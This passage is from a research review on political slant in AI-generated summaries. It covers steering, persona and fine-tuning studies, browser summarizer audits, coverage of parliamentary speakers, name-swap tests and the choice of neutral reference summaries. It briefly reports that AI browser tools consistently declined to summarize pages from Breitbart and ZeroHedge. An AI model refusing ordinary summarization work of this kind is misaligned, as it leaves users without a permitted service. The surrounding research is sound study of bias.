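Of the three tasks, rewriting is the closest to summarizing because the model has a source text to follow. Although the prompt asked for neutral wording, steering to the left consistently produced fluent progressive framing, while steering to the right often made the text less fluent. An internal viewpoint can evidently override a request for neutrality, at least in one direction. The labeling results suggest that this may happen because a model that treats left-wing wording as the norm would remove less of it. However, the models had only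 one sentence to rewrite, so they had almost no facts to choose between.

### Steering summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries, but did not steer along a political direction. They used 13 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarized chat conversations in one sentence, news articles in three and scientific papers in ten. For each property, the researchers averaged the difference in activations over 100 pairs of contrasting texts, then steered with that average at strengths from −5 to 5.

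Steering changed topic, sentiment and readability as intended. In news summaries by the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment score was −0.08 with a neutral prompt. It rose to 0.27 when the prompt asked for a positive summary, to 0.20 with steering at strength 1, and to 0.79 with steering at strength 2. In larger models, prompting worked about as well as steering. Toxicity barely changed until the strength exceeded 2, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it.

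At steering strengths above 2, the models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as good news that was not in the article when the researchers steered toward positive sentiment. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the property being steered. Summaries from larger models deteriorated less under strong steering. Steering for sentiment produced more invented facts than steering for readability, which Braun and colleagues say is because sentiment depends more on content.

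A political viewpoint also depends on content, so it may well behave more like sentiment than readability. If so, strong political steering would produce false claims that a faithfulness check could catch, while moderate steering could slant a summary using only true claims. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction, which is based on the sentiment results. The topic results partly support it, because they show that steering can affect what a summary covers as well as its tone. A model steered toward construction would presumably give more space to the fall in building permits, which is evidence against the cap.

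Combining steering with prompting had the largest effect. In Gemma 3 12B, steering needed a strength of about 1.5 to move the average sentiment by half a point on its own, but only 0.5 with a matching prompt. Steering only the tokens where the model was not already far enough in the intended direction did less damage to the text but also weakened the control. A study of political summaries would therefore have to report quality alongside slant, or a badly written summary could be mistaken for a strongly partisan one.

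### Role-play and fine-tuning compared

Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, compared two ways of assigning a viewpoint, role-play and fine-tuning. For role-play, they told seven models to "act as a politically left-wing person" or a right-wing one. They also tested versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B fine-tuned on partisan material derived from Reddit and Truth Social, so only these two models allow a direct comparison of the methods.

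The audit had four parts, none of which involved summaries:

| Quality | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Took the Political Compass Test and gave opinions on subjects such as the Republican Party; the fine-tuned versions also answered logic questions |
| Fairness | Completed sentences about politicians and about invented people described as liberal or conservative |
| Truthfulness | Answered 259 questions about common misconceptions and political knowledge |
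| Persuasiveness | Wrote arguments on abortion regulation, health care and a carbon tax, which 192 people read |

Role-play and fine-tuning both moved the models' political positions. The role-playing versions stayed to the left of the fine-tuned ones whichever side they were assigned, which suggests that role-play preserves more of a model's original leaning.

The fairness test is the most relevant to framing. Each invented person appeared once as a liberal and once as a conservative, with everything else unchanged. The researchers compared how positively the model completed the two descriptions. In the table, a positive score means the model treated conservatives better, and a negative score means it treated liberals better. A difference of 1 is equivalent to the model describing four of the 40 people positively instead of neutrally.

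| Model and method | Left-wing version | Right-wing version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, role-play | −1.62 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B, role-play | −3.25 | 2.50 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuning | −1.25 | 0.50 |

Role-play produced more favoritism than fine-tuning every time, even though fine-tuning changed stated positions more. A model's questionnaire score is therefore a poor guide to how it will describe people. Role-play may produce more favoritism because models treat "act as" as a cue to perform, and they may portray a partisan as someone who dislikes opponents.

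Fine-tuning reduced accuracy more than role-play did. The right-wing version of Mistral answered 27 percent of the logic questions correctly, down from 51 percent before fine-tuning, and truthfulness generally fell more in the fine-tuned versions. The right-wing version of Llama, however, did almost as well on logic as before. Korver and colleagues think the losses are partly due to the social media posts used for fine-tuning, which nobody had checked for accuracy. The comparison therefore covers only fine-tuning on this material, and a party that trained a model on its policy papers could get a different result.

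The paper also reports a correlation of about −0.55 between political alignment and truthfulness on sensitive questions. Its alignment scores run from left to right, so more right-wing models tended to score lower on truthfulness. The paper describes this as stronger alignment going with lower truthfulness, but the correlation doesn't show that strongly left-wing models scored lower too.

If these results carry over to summaries, role-play would mainly lead to unfair wording about opponents, and fine-tuning to more factual errors. The increase in errors is less certain, because a model that has lost a fact during fine-tuning can still copy it from the article.

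### Viewpoints acquired by accident

Fine-tuning can also give a model a viewpoint that nobody intended. Besides the economics answers, which had a deliberate lean, Graham and colleagues built datasets resembling ordinary commercial ones. One contained 50 answers to workplace questions about hiring, performance reviews and conflicts, written like a human resources consultant's advice. The answers often explained individual problems in structural terms. Training GPT-4.1 on them moved its answers on unrelated subjects about 90 percent as far to the left as training on the openly left-leaning economics answers did. Practical business advice with a slight lean, on matters such as pricing and portfolios, had about three-quarters of the effect of the corresponding economics data.

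The researchers measured each shift by having a judge model score answers before and after training:

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before fine-tuning

The judge's own politics could distort these scores, but the pattern also appeared in multiple-choice questions that needed no judge. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 12B than in GPT-4.1. The left-leaning economics data shifted Gemma's answers by 0.09 and GPT-4.1's by 0.17, while the right-leaning data shifted them by 0.04 and 0.19.

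Even economics answers written to be balanced moved GPT-4.1 to the right of where it started. Mixing in an equal number of general-purpose examples reduced the political shifts but didn't eliminate them. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original in all ten political categories, while the right-leaning model still differed in two.

When Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 shifted nearly as much on economics but far less on other subjects. Assigning it a persona, such as an economist who emphasizes market efficiency, strongly changed its tone but did not change its ideology as coherently. Personas may therefore affect the framing of a summary more than its selection of facts, though the study tested only answers to questions.

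Zhang, Yang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on one political topic changed its stance on others (*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*). They looked for the cause in individual neurons, the model's smallest computing units, and tried to find ways to prevent the spread.

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own advice and then uses it to summarize the news risks drift in the summaries. The company could check for this by having the model summarize the same articles before and after training and comparing the favorability gaps. Comparing only the trained model's summaries could miss the drift, because its default summary would have drifted too.

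### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues used further training for the opposite purpose. Their method, Political Consistency Training, rewards a model for treating matching subjects from the left and the right the same way. It aims to make the model both even-handed and helpful, because a model can easily achieve either one alone. It could be even-handed but useless by hedging about everything, or helpful by arguing whatever a user wants, which can manipulate readers in either direction.

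The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position was, and a judge model rewarded direct, substantive answers. The other half simply asked the model to tell the user about a topic. For each of those topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge scored the new answer by where it fell between them, and also by its helpfulness:

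reward = points for balance × points for helpfulness

| | Broken answer | Evasive answer | Helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Some slant | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strong slant | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Because the points are multiplied, an answer that avoids the question can't score high. A helpful answer with some slant scores 6, more than a balanced but evasive one.

After training, the model's score for even-handed rhetoric rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and its score for helpfulness rose from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best commercial model tested, scored 47.4 and 87.6 percent. GPT-5.5, which was not the judge used in training, scored these results, so the gains were not simply the result of fitting the training judge's preferences. With three other judges, the model scored between 45 and 60 percent for even-handed rhetoric, still higher than the models compared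 with it.

Instructing the model was less effective than training it. Adding Anthropic's published even-handedness prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its rhetoric score from 39.3 to 50.8 percent but lowered its helpfulness from 64.3 to 52.4 percent. Balancing instructions also had mixed results in the Swiss court study.

The paper has no results on summaries. Its list of manipulative techniques covers selection, framing and sourcing, so the training could plausibly improve all of these in a summary. But the definition of balance would need to change, because the training rewards the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing answer, and a summary should reflect its source. Given a lopsided report, a model that aimed for the midpoint might give each side equal space and misrepresent the report. The midpoint also depends on the two slanted answers. When GPT-5.5 was tried as the writer, only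 45 percent of its pairs differed enough to be usable.

The training might make a model equally willing to write for either side. It should not stop the model from adopting a viewpoint on request, since half of the prompts reward it for making a one-sided case. When Kennedy and colleagues tested the same base model, it produced recognizably left-wing or right-wing summaries only about one time in ten. Giving the trained version the same articles and prompts would show whether that rate rises for both sides, and whether its FAITHFUL summaries stay closer to the balance of their sources.

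## How summaries lean when no viewpoint is assigned

Suppose a pro-cap summary has a favorability gap of 0.5. If the same model's default summary of the same report has a gap of 0.25, the viewpoint accounts for only half of the lean. If the default summary's gap is −0.25, the viewpoint moved the selection by 0.75, which is more than the pro-cap summary's own gap. Framing can also mislead about the viewpoint's effect, because a model that tones down partisan language whenever it summarizes may also tone down a summary that is supposed to be partisan.

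A default summary can also lean because its source does. Most studies of default summaries therefore compare each one with its source.

### News summaries in three browsers

Many people now summarize articles with tools built into their browsers, without writing a prompt. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested these tools in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. They sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 US outlets, five each from the left, center and right. A script opened every article in each browser and requested the standard summary in a new conversation. All three browsers returned usable summaries for 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

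GPT-5.2 scored the articles and the summaries for ideological bias, from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right). Averaged over the browsers, 28.3 percent of the 2,919 left-leaning articles and 33.3 percent of the 2,477 right-leaning ones received less biased summaries. Of the 8,381 neutral articles, 94.7 percent received neutral summaries. A typical browser's summaries therefore reduced the slant of about 1,650 articles and added slant to about 440 neutral ones.

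Part of the reduction may come from how GPT-5.2 scored the texts. It was instructed to ignore viewpoints that a writer only quotes, paraphrases or describes. If an opinion article states that the rent cap drives builders away, its summary might begin "The article argues that the rent cap drives builders away." That summary could score as neutral because it describes the viewpoint instead of expressing it, even if it passes on the same one-sided selection of facts. The scores are therefore better evidence that the framing changed than that readers see different facts.

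GPT-5.2 also makes labeling mistakes. In a check of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, 80 percent of its ideological labels matched a human annotator's, and most of the rest differed by one point on the scale. If it wrongly labels a neutral article as slanted and then labels the summary correctly, the browser appears to have removed a slant that never existed. But such errors should also cause many summaries of neutral articles to be labeled slanted, and only about 5 percent were labeled that way, so the errors probably explain little of the reduction. Slant that GPT-5.2 misses in short summaries could explain more.

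The audit's coverage of right-wing sites is incomplete. Xia and colleagues had planned to include Breitbart, a right-wing news site, and the financial blog ZeroHedge, but dropped both because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages.

### Praise and criticism of the two parties

Xia and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 label each text as positive, neutral or negative toward Democrats and, separately, toward Republicans. The table shows the percentage of articles whose summaries were more neutral than the articles themselves.

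| Article's stance | Number of articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Democrats | 752 | 37 | 38 | 30 | 34.9 |
| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 37 | 33 | 30 | 33.3 |
| Favorable to Republicans | 835 | 53 | 40 | 31 | 41.2 |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 24 | 24 | 20 | 22.6 |

The browsers treated praise and criticism of Democrats almost alike, but they neutralized praise of Republicans nearly twice as often as criticism of them. To find out why, the researchers read 20 of the articles, five from each group, along with their summaries. They concluded that praise often comes from an article's framing and criticism from its substance. A summarizer can turn "the city's bold rent cap" into "the city's rent cap" and lose only the praise. But if an article's main point is that the cap has reduced building, removing the criticism would remove the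 main point too.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it should also apply to Democrats, and the table shows hardly any difference for them. The researchers add that criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in articles that mainly praise Republicans, so it disappears easily when space is short. Of the articles critical of Democrats, 27 percent were also favorable to Republicans, while only 14 percent of those critical of Republicans were also favorable to Democrats. If so, part of the asymmetry comes from fact selection, because the summaries omit the side theme.

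Neither reason can explain the differences between browsers, because they all summarized the same articles. Edge neutralized 53 percent of the pro-Republican articles, while Comet neutralized 31 percent. Edge also reduced ideological bias in 53 percent of right-leaning articles but only 34 percent of left-leaning ones, whereas Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally.

Edge usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6 percent of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 percent of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may have a real bias toward softening pro-Republican content.

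A habit like Edge's would distort a test of assigned viewpoints. All nine models that Kennedy and colleagues tested had more trouble writing right-leaning summaries than left-leaning ones. If some of them softened right-leaning articles by default, the RIGHT prompt had to offset that softening first. Kennedy and colleagues did not compare the models' default summaries with the articles in this way, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

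### Topics and outlets

The direction of the lean also depends on the subject. Xia and colleagues sorted the articles into 19 topics and calculated a partisan shift for each:

partisan shift = (left-leaning articles made neutral − right-leaning articles made neutral) + (neutral articles moved right − neutral articles moved left)

For immigration, the browsers neutralized 16 percent of left-leaning articles and 36 percent of right-leaning ones, and moved 2 percent of neutral articles right and 10 percent left. The shift is (16 − 36) + (2 − 10) = −28 points, where a negative result means that the summaries moved left overall. The same calculation gives −17 for gender and diversity and −13 for abortion. Summaries about Israel and the Middle East, guns, religion and the economy were among those that moved furthest right.

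The researchers suggest that summaries tend to move toward the party that voters associate with a topic. That fits abortion and the economy but not immigration, a traditionally Republican issue that had one of the largest shifts to the left. The results on guns are also puzzling, because *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* found that older models' default summaries leaned toward the Democrats, most strongly on gun control. Until someone applies both measures to the same summaries, measuring a separate baseline for each topic and model is safer than assuming that default summaries lean one way.

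The slant of the summaries also varied with the outlet's politics. Among neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6 percent received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9 percent received right-leaning summaries and 1 percent received left-leaning ones. The browsers were especially likely to neutralize articles that went against their outlet's politics. They neutralized 62 percent of right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42 percent in centrist outlets.

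The outlet's name may influence a browser's model, just as names affected which articles the models chose in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Or an article that GPT-5.2 labeled neutral could still have a mild slant typical of its outlet, which the summary made easier to see. Swapping the outlets' names would distinguish between these explanations.

### Accurate sentences and missing facts

To measure accuracy, Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 divide each summary into sentences that made sense by themselves. The model then compared each sentence with the article and labeled it supported, contradicted or unverifiable:

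accuracy = supported sentences ÷ all sentences in the summary

On average across the three browsers, 82.8 percent of summary sentences were accurate, 2.5 percent were contradicted and 14.7 percent were unverifiable. Accuracy was 88.3 percent for Edge, 83.4 percent for Comet and 76.6 percent for Chrome. It was nearly the same for left, center and right outlets. GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels for 94 percent of a sample of 880 sentences.

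Of the 163 inaccurate sentences people found in the same sample, only nine contained a claim with no basis in the article. The most common fault was attributing a statement to the wrong person or to too many people. One article reported a rights advocate's prediction that about 200 immigration agents would begin pre-dawn sweeps in Chicago. The summary attributed these details to "rights advocates and local officials", which made it seem that officials backed one advocate's claim.

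Like other sentence-by-sentence checks of faithfulness, this method can't detect omissions. Leaving out a complicated fact could even raise a summary's score, since the model might have misreported it.

The audit still contains some evidence of omission. A separate classifier labeled 49 percent of the articles as negative in tone, compared with 35 to 38 percent of the summaries, depending on the browser. But 8.8 percent of articles that were not negative received negative summaries. The researchers read 159 articles that had this result in all three browsers and found that the summaries condensed the criticism and mostly dropped the context that softened it. They found much the same in 70 articles whose summaries were all more fearful than the originals. One was a 20-paragraph MSNBC article about promised "DOGE dividend checks", payments to the public out of government savings. The article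 built up its case with quotations from both sides and detailed arithmetic, while the summaries opened with the statement that the checks were almost certainly not coming.

The order of facts alone could have a similar effect. One article first reported that firefighters had brought a fire under control, then described how it started. All three summaries began with the outbreak and scored as more fearful than the article. The researchers chose these cases because the tone had worsened, so they show how accurate sentences can mislead but not how often browsers omit important context.

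### Which speeches survive

Omission is easier to measure in a debate because each speech has a known speaker. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006. Five models summarized each debate with four methods, once from the original languages and once from the official English translation, producing 2,000 summaries.

Another model, Qwen3, then read each summary and wrote down what it attributed to each speaker. The researchers compared this reconstruction with the speech using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. It has two components:

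- Recall is how much of the original speech appears in the reconstruction, so low recall indicates omission.
- Precision is how much of the reconstruction the speech supports, so low precision indicates misrepresentation.

Scoring each speaker separately can catch misattributed opinions that a comparison with the whole debate misses. In a test case, John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste and Ringo prefers pastries. When the researchers compared summaries with the whole debate, one that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72, higher than an accurate paraphrase, at 0.62. When they scored each speaker separately, the swapped version scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56.

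Speaking order had the largest effect on how well a summary represented a speech. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored the last speakers and often left out those in the middle entirely. Speaking order affected GPT-5 the least.

People who spoke languages other than English also fared worse in the Claude models' summaries. Summarizing from the official English translation did not close the gap. The researchers suspect that the translations had already lost some content, since the Parliament often translated speeches through an intermediate language.

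The Claude summaries covered left-of-center parties better, mainly because they included more of what those parties' speakers said (higher recall) rather than because they misrepresented the other parties. Phi-4 had a similar lean, but the researchers could measure it only after reducing the effect of speaking order, because the model had been leaving out too many speakers from every party.

The simplest remedy, telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers, had no significant effect on the advantage of speaking at a favorable time. It worked better to have the model summarize each speech separately under fixed headings (such as the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals), then combine these notes into a summary of the debate. In a more elaborate version, the model also merged the notes under each heading across all speeches before writing the final summary.

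Both versions gave the model smaller tasks, and the more elaborate one reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models. Some of that reduction came from the Claude models and GPT-5 representing the opening speakers less well. The differences between languages and parties mostly remained.

These results don't prove that the models favored left-wing parties as such. The analysis controlled for when people spoke, but not for how clearly they spoke or how many concrete proposals they made, so left-of-center speeches may have been easier to summarize. Ruling this out would require giving the models the same speech under different party labels.

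### Swapping Biden and Trump

In a similar earlier experiment, Zhou and Tan (*Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, 2023) took 157,648 news articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced one name with the other throughout each article and ran both versions through four summarizers. Because only the name had changed, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the name.

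The three summarizers that wrote their own sentences mentioned Trump less often than Biden when summarizing otherwise identical articles. They were also less likely to use the word "administration" when the article was about Trump, which could make the government's actions seem more like his own. The results for Trump were broadly similar when his name was swapped with Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's. The summaries differed most when the politician was the main subject of the article.

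Zhou and Tan explicitly decline to call the summaries anti-Trump. Being named less often hurts a politician in a story about a success but helps in a story about a scandal. Some differences also have an innocent explanation. The summarizers were more likely to call Biden "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president. The three that wrote their own sentences had been trained to summarize using news from 2007 to 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that time.

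Swapping the names in an article can also make it implausible, as when Biden faces Trump's impeachment, and a model may react to the implausibility as well as to the name. All four summarizers predate GPT-3, so the lasting contribution is the method. Using it on a current model's default summaries would show how much of their lean comes from the names in an article.

### Keeping the author's stance

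*P3SUM* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) measured how summaries drift from the author's political position. A classifier labeled 500 articles and their summaries as left, center or right. For each of the six models tested, the summary's label differed from the article's more than half the time, and about a quarter of summaries moved to a partisan extreme.

Human-written summaries did no better. In two standard collections, 57 and 61 percent of them had a different label from the article. In one of these, XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, 38 percent moved from left to right on the three-point scale. The BBC's own summaries are unlikely to have reversed an article's politics so often. The classifier was based on American political news, so it probably misread many short British texts, and similar errors may account for some of the drift in the models' summaries.

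Liu and colleagues then built a summarizer, also called P3SUM, that tries to prevent drift. Instead of writing one token at a time, it starts with random noise in place of the whole summary and refines it in 1,000 steps. At each step, the classifier estimates the political label of the draft, and the program adjusts the draft toward the article's label:

adjusted draft = draft + λ × (the change that most increases the probability of the article's label)

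The number λ sets the strength of the adjustment. On three news collections, P3SUM's summaries had the same label as the article 54 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 34, 40 and 52 percent without the adjustment. The best competing system on each collection scored between 49 and 54 percent. Instructing the other models to preserve the author's stance helped in some cases and hurt in others.

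These gains are modest, especially since the same classifier guided and graded the summaries. A summary whose label matches the article's can still select facts unfairly. Liu and colleagues observe that existing systems' summaries were highly factual but often presented only one side of the article. P3SUM addresses this indirectly, since it controls the overall label but doesn't check which facts are missing. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* later targeted the article's moral language more directly by giving the model a list of words to keep.

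Liu and colleagues, in the P3SUM study, count a neutral summary of a right-leaning editorial as a failure, while Xia and colleagues, in their browser audit, count it as an improvement. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality has a drawback, because a journalist's emphasis and tone can show readers how urgent or important an event is.

### Changes in tone and readers' choices

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that models changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42 percent of cases on average, and gave extra weight to the beginning of the source in 10.12 percent. The researchers call the changes in sentiment "framing bias", but a positive or negative tone does not by itself favor a political side. For example, a summary of the rent-cap report could be positive about lower rents or about the prospect of repealing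 the cap.

Most of the changes were small. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), a version of the study with fewer models, breaks them down for 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. In the interviews, the tone usually moved between negative and neutral, in both directions, and switched between positive and negative less than 1 percent of the time. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

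Extra weight on the beginning could matter more for political slant, because loaded words were concentrated in the first quarter of the news articles that Fan and colleagues studied. A summary that draws heavily on the opening may pick up more of these words and may also favor whichever side the journalist quoted first.

The researchers also tested whether changes in tone affect decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original product reviews or models' summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62 percent, although the university describes it as "32% more likely".

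That is a large effect, but the researchers deliberately chose summaries that changed the tone drastically, for instance from negative to positive. Ordinary summaries would presumably affect readers much less. The products included headsets, headlamps and radios, and someone with settled views on rent control may be harder to sway than a shopper.

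## What can serve as a neutral reference summary

A model's default summary can be slanted even when no one has assigned the model a viewpoint. Comparing the default with a summary written from an assigned viewpoint shows how much the viewpoint changed the summary, but not how far the summary is from neutral. To measure that, researchers need a reference that they have some reason to call neutral. The five main candidates each depend on an assumption that can fail.

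| Reference | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The source itself | The source's balance is the right one | The source is one-sided |
| An expert's summary | The expert chose and worded the facts fairly | The expert has views of their own, or wrote for another purpose |
| The model's default summary | The model is neutral unless told otherwise | The default leans |
| One summary of left, center and right reports | The outlets' slants cancel out | All the outlets leave out the same fact, or one side has more reports |
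| A pair of opposed summaries | The dispute has two sides that answer each other | The sides argue about different things, or there is a third position |

The clear advantage of using the source as the reference is that a summary is supposed to represent it. Xia and colleagues did this in their browser audit, and the favorability gap also relies on the source. But a summary that keeps the balance of a landlords' press release also keeps its slant. That suits a reader who wants to know what the landlords said, but not one who wants to know how the rent cap is working. The source also can't show which facts a short summary should drop.

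An expert's summary does show this, because the expert also had to leave things out. Cho and colleagues used summaries from a Swiss law blog as their expert reference. For news, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *NeuS*, used AllSides roundups. They collected 3,564 sets of articles, each with a left, a center and a right report on the same event and an expert's neutral summary.

Their score for loaded language ignores any word that also appears in the expert's summary. This makes sense for a word like "riot", which a neutral report on a riot needs, but it also hides any slant in the expert's wording. If the expert wrote that building permits "dwindled" under the cap, a model could repeat the word without affecting its score.

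Experts' summaries can also be unbalanced. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) checked whether summaries of reviews, tweets and debates represented each group of people in proportion to its share of the source. The human-written reference summaries often failed this test, as did the models'.

### The default summary and the Polarization Index

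*When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, by Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, is the main study that uses the default summary as its reference. The researchers used Google News to collect 20,344 articles from 2019 to 2024 on abortion, guns, health care, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models wrote partisan and default summaries of each article, and the researchers compared them to see which party's version the default summaries resembled more.

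They measured resemblance by how hard it was to tell two sets of summaries apart. One classifier learned to distinguish Democratic summaries from default ones, and another learned to distinguish Republican summaries from default ones. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The Polarization Index is the difference between the two classifiers' accuracies:

Polarization Index = accuracy at telling Democratic from default − accuracy at telling Republican from default

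Suppose the classifiers are right 55 percent of the time for Democratic summaries and 60 percent for Republican ones. The index is then −5 points. The Democratic summaries are harder to tell apart from the default ones, so the default is closer to the Democratic version. A positive index would mean the default is closer to the Republican version.

| Model | Abortion | Guns | Health care | Immigration | LGBTQ+ rights | Average |
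|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | −4.30 | −5.21 | −6.14 | −5.66 | −2.98 | −4.86 |
| Mistral 7B | −3.51 | −1.14 | −2.83 | −2.95 | −1.87 | −2.46 |
| PaLM 2 | −2.39 | −9.49 | −4.14 | −0.89 | −2.83 | −3.95 |
| Vicuna 7B | −0.96 | 1.33 | 0.75 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.04 |
| Average | −2.79 | −3.63 | −3.09 | −2.57 | −2.05 | −2.83 |

The index is negative in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and topic. It averages −2.83 points and is lowest for PaLM 2 on guns, at −9.49. Vicuna's average is almost exactly zero. Vijay and colleagues conclude that the default summaries lean toward the Democrats.

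### What a negative index can mean

The classifiers were not much better than guessing. On abortion, their accuracy across models ranged from 52 to 67 percent for Democratic summaries, with an average of 55.5 percent, and from 53 to 69 percent for Republican ones, with an average of 58.0 percent. Either the party instructions changed the summaries very little or the classifiers missed much of the change. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the results mostly point the same way, but the lean they suggest is small.

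A more serious problem is that the index compares two distances without fixing the position of anything. Imagine a scale on which negative numbers are left, positive numbers are right and zero is neutral:

| | Democratic summary | Default summary | Republican summary | Sign of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1 | 0 | 2 | Negative |
| Model B | −3 | −1 | 1 | Zero |

Model A's default summary is neutral, but its index is negative because the model follows the Republican instruction more strongly than the Democratic one. Model B's default summary leans left, but its index is zero because both partisan versions are equally far from the default. A negative index could therefore mean that the default leans Democratic, that the model exaggerates when it writes as a Republican, or both.

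The classifiers may also have used nonpolitical differences. LLaMA's default summaries averaged 155 words, its Democratic ones 164 and its Republican ones 169, so length alone could make the Republican ones easier to tell apart from the default ones. Length can't explain everything, because PaLM 2's index was negative even though its Democratic summaries differed more in length from its default ones than its Republican summaries did. But the five words most typical of Republican summaries about guns included "find", "news" and "issue", none of which expresses a position.

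When the researchers tested the classifiers on summaries by a different model, accuracy fell to about 53 percent for both parties. The classifiers lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing, which suggests that they had partly learned patterns specific to one model rather than a party's language.

The index also doesn't account for any slant in the articles themselves. If most of the articles that Google News returned leaned Democratic, faithful default summaries would too. All four models date from 2023, so the figures are poor evidence about current ones. The default summary is still a good baseline for measuring what an instruction changed, since the same model wrote both texts from the same article. But the study doesn't show that the default summary is neutral, and argues that it isn't.

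Real articles make better reference points than a model's own partisan summaries, because their slant doesn't depend on how well the model follows instructions. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from center outlets, then measured how similar each summary was to articles on the same event from a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet.

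Most summaries were about equally similar to the left-leaning and right-leaning articles. Gemini's were slightly closer to the right-leaning articles than GPT's were, but the difference was only 0.005 on a scale where identical texts score 1. The method is limited because similarity reflects length, style and subject matter as well as politics. A summary could match the left-leaning article better just because both mention the same court hearing.

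### Combining left, center and right reports

A summary of several outlets' reports can include facts that any one of them left out. Lee and colleagues aimed for this by training models to write the expert's neutral summary from the three reports. They note that a center report may still be biased, so copying it would not be enough.

Combining reports doesn't settle how to word a fact when the outlets disagree. In one example, a fatal shooting at a protest in Portland, headlines called the person who fired a "suspect" or a "gunman", and the person who died a "protester" or a "victim". A combined summary has to choose between these words because they can't be averaged. The models also sometimes invented politically biased content, so a summary drawn from all three reports can contain slant that was in none of them.

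Combining reports also can't recover a fact that every outlet missed. If all three reports on the rent cap relied on the same city press release, they could all omit the complaints about repairs. Whoever combines the reports still has to decide how much space to give each side.

### Proportional or equal shares

Suppose the reports contain six facts in favor of the rent cap and two against it, and the summary has room for four. A proportional summary keeps three in favor and one against, the same ratio as in the reports, while an equal summary keeps two of each.

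| Summary | Favorable facts | Unfavorable facts | Favorability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 |
| Equal | 2 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0.33 − 1.00 = −0.67 |

No four-fact summary can follow both the equal rule and the proportional rule. The favorability gap assumes the proportional rule, so by that measure the equal summary is heavily slanted against the cap. Under the equal rule, the proportional summary is slanted in favor of the cap, because it includes three points for it and one against.

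There are good reasons for both rules. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) traces equal representation to the idea that society should make up for undeserved inequalities. In the rent-cap dispute, the source may contain only two facts against the cap because reporters spoke to few builders. But it may also contain more facts in favor of the cap because the cap is working. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) warns that giving opposing views equal treatment can make a less credible one seem just as valid.

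*Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) takes no position on which rule is better, but describes a looser version of the proportional rule, borrowed from US rules on discrimination in hiring. A summary passes if every group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The proportional summary passes because it includes half of each side's facts. The equal summary includes a third of the favorable facts and all of the unfavorable ones, so it fails. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues define the proportional and equal rules and let users set any other target. A researcher who calls a summary neutral therefore has to state which target it meets.

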